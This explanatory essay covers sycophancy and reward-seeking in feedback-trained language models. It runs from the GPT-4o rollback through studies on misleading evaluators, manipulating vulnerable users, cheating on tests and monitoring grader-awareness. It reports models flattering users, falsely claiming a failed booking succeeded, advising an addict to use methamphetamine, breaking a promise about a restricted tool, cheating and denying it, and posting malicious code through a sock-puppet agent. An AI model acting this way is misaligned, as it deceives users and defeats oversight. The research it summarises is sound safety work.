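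The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions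 against the test results and released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI, the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI also acknowledges that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

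### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

The sequence of events is well established because OpenAI knew what it had changed, what its tests had shown and when it released the model. The cause is less certain. OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy, without qualification, to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, in what it called an early assessment, it said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have contributed in combination. It believed that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

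Nothing in the second account attributes the incident to the thumbs-up button as definitely as people often do when they retell it. Neither account mentions training the same update again without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious test.

Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.4 more reward than a flattering one, and two changes to training each cut this lead by 0.25. Either change alone leaves the honest answer 0.15 ahead, so testing each one separately reveals no problem. Together they put the flattering answer 0.1 ahead, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely with every update.

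OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block it, even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. These promises address the decision that failed, which was to release the update. OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions. That would help if people tire of flattery, but someone who likes hearing that they are right may stay satisfied for years.

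### People and reward models that favour agreement

Controlled experiments can show whether human approval produces sycophancy, but one company's account of a single update can't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found all five sycophantic in several ways. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hinted at a wrong answer.

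The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had a language model describe each pair of responses by features such as whether a response was truthful, well written, or in line with the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which response people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. With everything else equal, it raised a response's chance of being chosen by about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped, so the problem arises when a truthful response would contradict the user's beliefs.

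Sharma and colleagues created such conflicts by collecting 266 misconceptions and having a user state each one confidently. The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored a well-written response that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges also preferred the explained correction less often as the misconceptions became harder to spot.

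Human preferences are only part of the cause, though. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which increased some forms of sycophancy but not others.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model for human approval affects people's ability to judge its answers. The model solved programming problems and answered questions about long passages of text, two tasks with known right answers. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The researchers compared these verdicts with the truth for answers the model gave before and after RLHF.

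Training raised the evaluators' approval by 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions and 14.3 points on the programs, but it did not make the answers correct more often. The share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

Evaluators' approval can rise without the model's answers becoming more accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve of 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 55% overall. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that evaluators approve of 64% of them, overall approval rises to 67%, though still only half the answers are correct.

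Nobody had trained the models to mislead. On the reading questions, they learned to pick out or invent evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for, so wrong programs more often passed the evaluators' own tests. The three-minute time limit probably made the effect larger, but a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up will often have spent far less time than that checking.

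Here the judges' approval kept rising, so only checking against an answer key revealed the problem. In the overoptimisation experiments, the judges' ratings could reveal it because their approval fell while predicted reward kept rising.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

A formula makes the difference between scattered mistakes (noise) and shared ones (bias) exact. Suppose an honest answer is better than a flattering one by some amount $q$, and $n$ people each estimate that amount. Their estimates are off by $b$ on average and scatter around their own average with variance $s^2$. If the people judge independently, the expected squared error of their combined estimate is

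$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{x} - q)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

More judgements shrink only the second term. When judges compare answers, bias can even make the majority vote less accurate as judgements are added. The table shows the chance that a majority vote picks the better of two answers in two cases. In the first, each judge is right 70% of the time and errs only at random. In the second, the worse answer flatters the judges, and each is right only 45% of the time.

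| Number of judges | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 11 | 92% | 37% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Although a single judge has a fair chance of resisting the flattery, the average rating of a thousand judges will almost always favor it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data come from an enormous number of people, so averaging removes nearly all the noise but leaves any bias they share.

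The same reasoning explains why the A/B test was falsely reassuring. It measured approval from the same kind of people who press the feedback buttons, so it largely repeated the measurement that may have caused the problem. The expert testers were few and their impressions vague, but they judged the model against an idea of how it should behave. If the bias $b$ is 0.5 and the scatter $s$ is 1, the average of a million user judgements has an expected squared error of about 0.25. The average of five unbiased expert judgements with the same scatter has an error of 0.2, so it is the better guide. Real experts have biases too, but they help most when their biases differ from those of users.

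When the simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object, researchers removed the evaluators' shared bias by changing what the evaluators could see. Chatbot developers could similarly give evaluators sources, test results or more time, or ask for their verdict after they have acted on the advice, though each of these takes more work than collecting a thumbs-up.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

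An average can also hide what happens to individuals. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, which covered therapy-like talk, travel booking, advice on risky actions, and political questions.

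The models reliably learned to game the feedback. In the booking task, a model learned to report that a failed booking had gone through, because users would give a good rating before finding out. In the therapy task, a model encouraged users' harmful habits.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users open to this kind of manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves and to manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. In one published example, its response advised a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

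Suppose encouragement of this kind raises the rating by one point with 2 users in 100 and lowers it by one point with the other 98. Encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 0.96, while encouraging only those two raises it by 0.02. That increase is probably too small to show up in an A/B test, but the model learns how to treat such users from their own conversations, where manipulation earns a full point of reward.

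Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to flag the trained models. Williams and colleagues also tried adding ordinary safety training and having another model filter out bad responses. Both helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation only became subtler. The simulated users responded as the researchers had instructed, so the experiment shows what behavior training can produce if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them.

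### Feedback from one user at a time

Training a reward model for each user would make this targeting easier. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment had to infer who was vulnerable from hints in the conversation, whereas a personalised model would have a record of the user's past approvals. If that record favours flattery, an accurate reward model will too, and testing it on held-out choices would not reveal a fault.

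Meta-learning reduces noise more than it reduces bias. In the formula above, a prior learned from thousands of other users amounts to a larger $n$. But if most of those users prefer answers that agree with them, the prior contains the same bias $b$, and a new user's few answers may never test it, as with the excess reward for long answers described earlier.

Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles make some chatbots more agreeable. In its first account of the update, OpenAI nevertheless promised more personalisation as part of its response, including several default personalities and ways for users to influence a conversation as it happens. Users could choose a blunter personality, but those who want constant praise could presumably choose that instead.

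One possible safeguard is to let personal feedback decide matters of taste, but limit it so that it can't outweigh a shared reward for accuracy. If a correct answer leads a false one by 1 point on the shared reward, and personal rewards can range only from −0.4 to 0.4, they can shrink the gap by at most 0.8, so the correct answer still scores higher. This works when something can check the facts. But when a user describes a plan to quit their job and open a shop, an encouraging answer may contain no false statements, and the user's own feedback can't settle whether it is too encouraging.

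### Sycophancy in later models

Newer models give in less readily than Claude 1.3 did, but they still give in under pressure. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) tested four commercial systems and three versions of the open model Olmo 3. Another language model played a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns and adapted its arguments to the replies. The test used 100 questions with a false premise and 100 unethical requests. Every model gave in more often as conversations grew longer, so tests with one or two objections underestimate the problem. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving in.

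Some of the models produce readable reasoning before they answer. In many of the conversations where such a model conceded, its reasoning still contained the correct position. Huang concludes that these failures do not come from a lack of knowledge. Teaching a model more facts wouldn't help if it already knows the right one and training rewarded it more for agreeing than for being correct.

Sycophancy rates also differ between current models. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy (lower is better) on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new releases. The tracker's questions differ from those of Sharma and colleagues, so comparing this score with the 98% for Claude 1.3 would not measure progress.

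### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

A model can flatter out of habit, because flattering phrases earned reward in training. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the output, such as a reward model or a set of tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, call this strategy reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw in a test by habit, without any representation of the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

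That makes reward-seeking hard to observe. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, dealt with this by changing what a model believes about the grader. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and style guides, which described a world where the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. For a coding feature $f$, such as a compact way of building a list, the measure is

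$$\text{gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users don't}) - P(f \mid \text{users prefer } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The swap matters because a model that has learned only that the grader likes $f$ might infer that users like it too, and use it for that reason.

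Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please one particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. It also measured a large change in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on tests. The cheating version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a much smaller change in a second model trained to cheat, which was based on Kimi K2.5. The difference between the two models matched Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each had taken up cheating.

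The main test used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run aimed purely at capability. On coding style, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

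| Copy of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late copy broke the promise before it had read any of the documents. So it was not honest by default, and became honest when it had reason to believe that honesty would be rewarded. In a simpler example, a late copy answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers.

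These copies had no safety training, so ChatGPT users never talked to them. Højmark and colleagues also found that the trend varied between tests, and could not rule out that some difference between the documents favoured one side. The study also does not show that GPT-4o was reward-seeking in April 2025. A habit of flattery would explain that incident just as well, and ordinary tests should be able to detect such a habit. Reward-seeking is more troubling because a reward-seeking model would treat the test as another grader to please.

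### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two months earlier, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

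On human feedback, the warning is that training gives models an incentive to score highly, which is different from teaching them to help. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) attributes this point jointly to Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, along with a description of RLHF as a temporary band-aid. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. In a later lecture, Christiano added that systems can detect a test and adjust to what the evaluator appears to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

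The experiments described above support his premise. Models trained for approval learn to get it by whatever means are easiest, and some also become sensitive to who is judging. The experiments provide much less support for the forecast, which depends on how quickly AI systems become more capable than people and whether developers slow down. A model that flatters users or breaks a promise in a coding test is still far from being able to resist a government.

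### Whether better graders are working

The reply to Christiano is that these are faults in grading, which developers are fixing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* lends this some support. It argues that current models are seriously misaligned, but mainly blames how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If so, better grading should remove much of the problem, although the essay leaves open how much would remain even with perfect incentives on today's training tasks.

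Visible cheating seems to have fallen during 2026. In July, the UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Around the same time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate that the evaluation group METR had recorded for any public model on its standard setup. OpenAI reports that the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely to take misaligned or destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or bypassing controls.

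By November, Gray Swan had found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 ordinary agent tasks, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so the improvement is not universal. The July and November tests used different tasks, so a fall from one to the other proves little. Comparisons on the same tasks are better evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a benchmark designed to tempt models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%.

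Monitoring has also improved, because developers can now look for signs of reward-seeking inside a model as well as in its text. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model's written reasoning never mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

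But a reward-seeking model that recognised a test would also rarely cheat on it. In the same post, peralice checked for this directly. In one environment built to invite cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Some of the solutions that looked honest also used different numbers from the ones Fable 5.2 had reported. This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have acted as a hint to behave well, which a more obedient model would follow without considering a grader.

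Christiano accepts part of the reply. Patel (2026), introducing an interview with him in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. Graders work while people can still tell a good answer from a persuasive one, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators were already losing that ability on reading questions and short programs. Running Højmark and colleagues' test on finished models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be a more demanding check than counting instances of cheating again. If those models stayed honest even after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, their low cheating rates would be much stronger evidence that the new training works.
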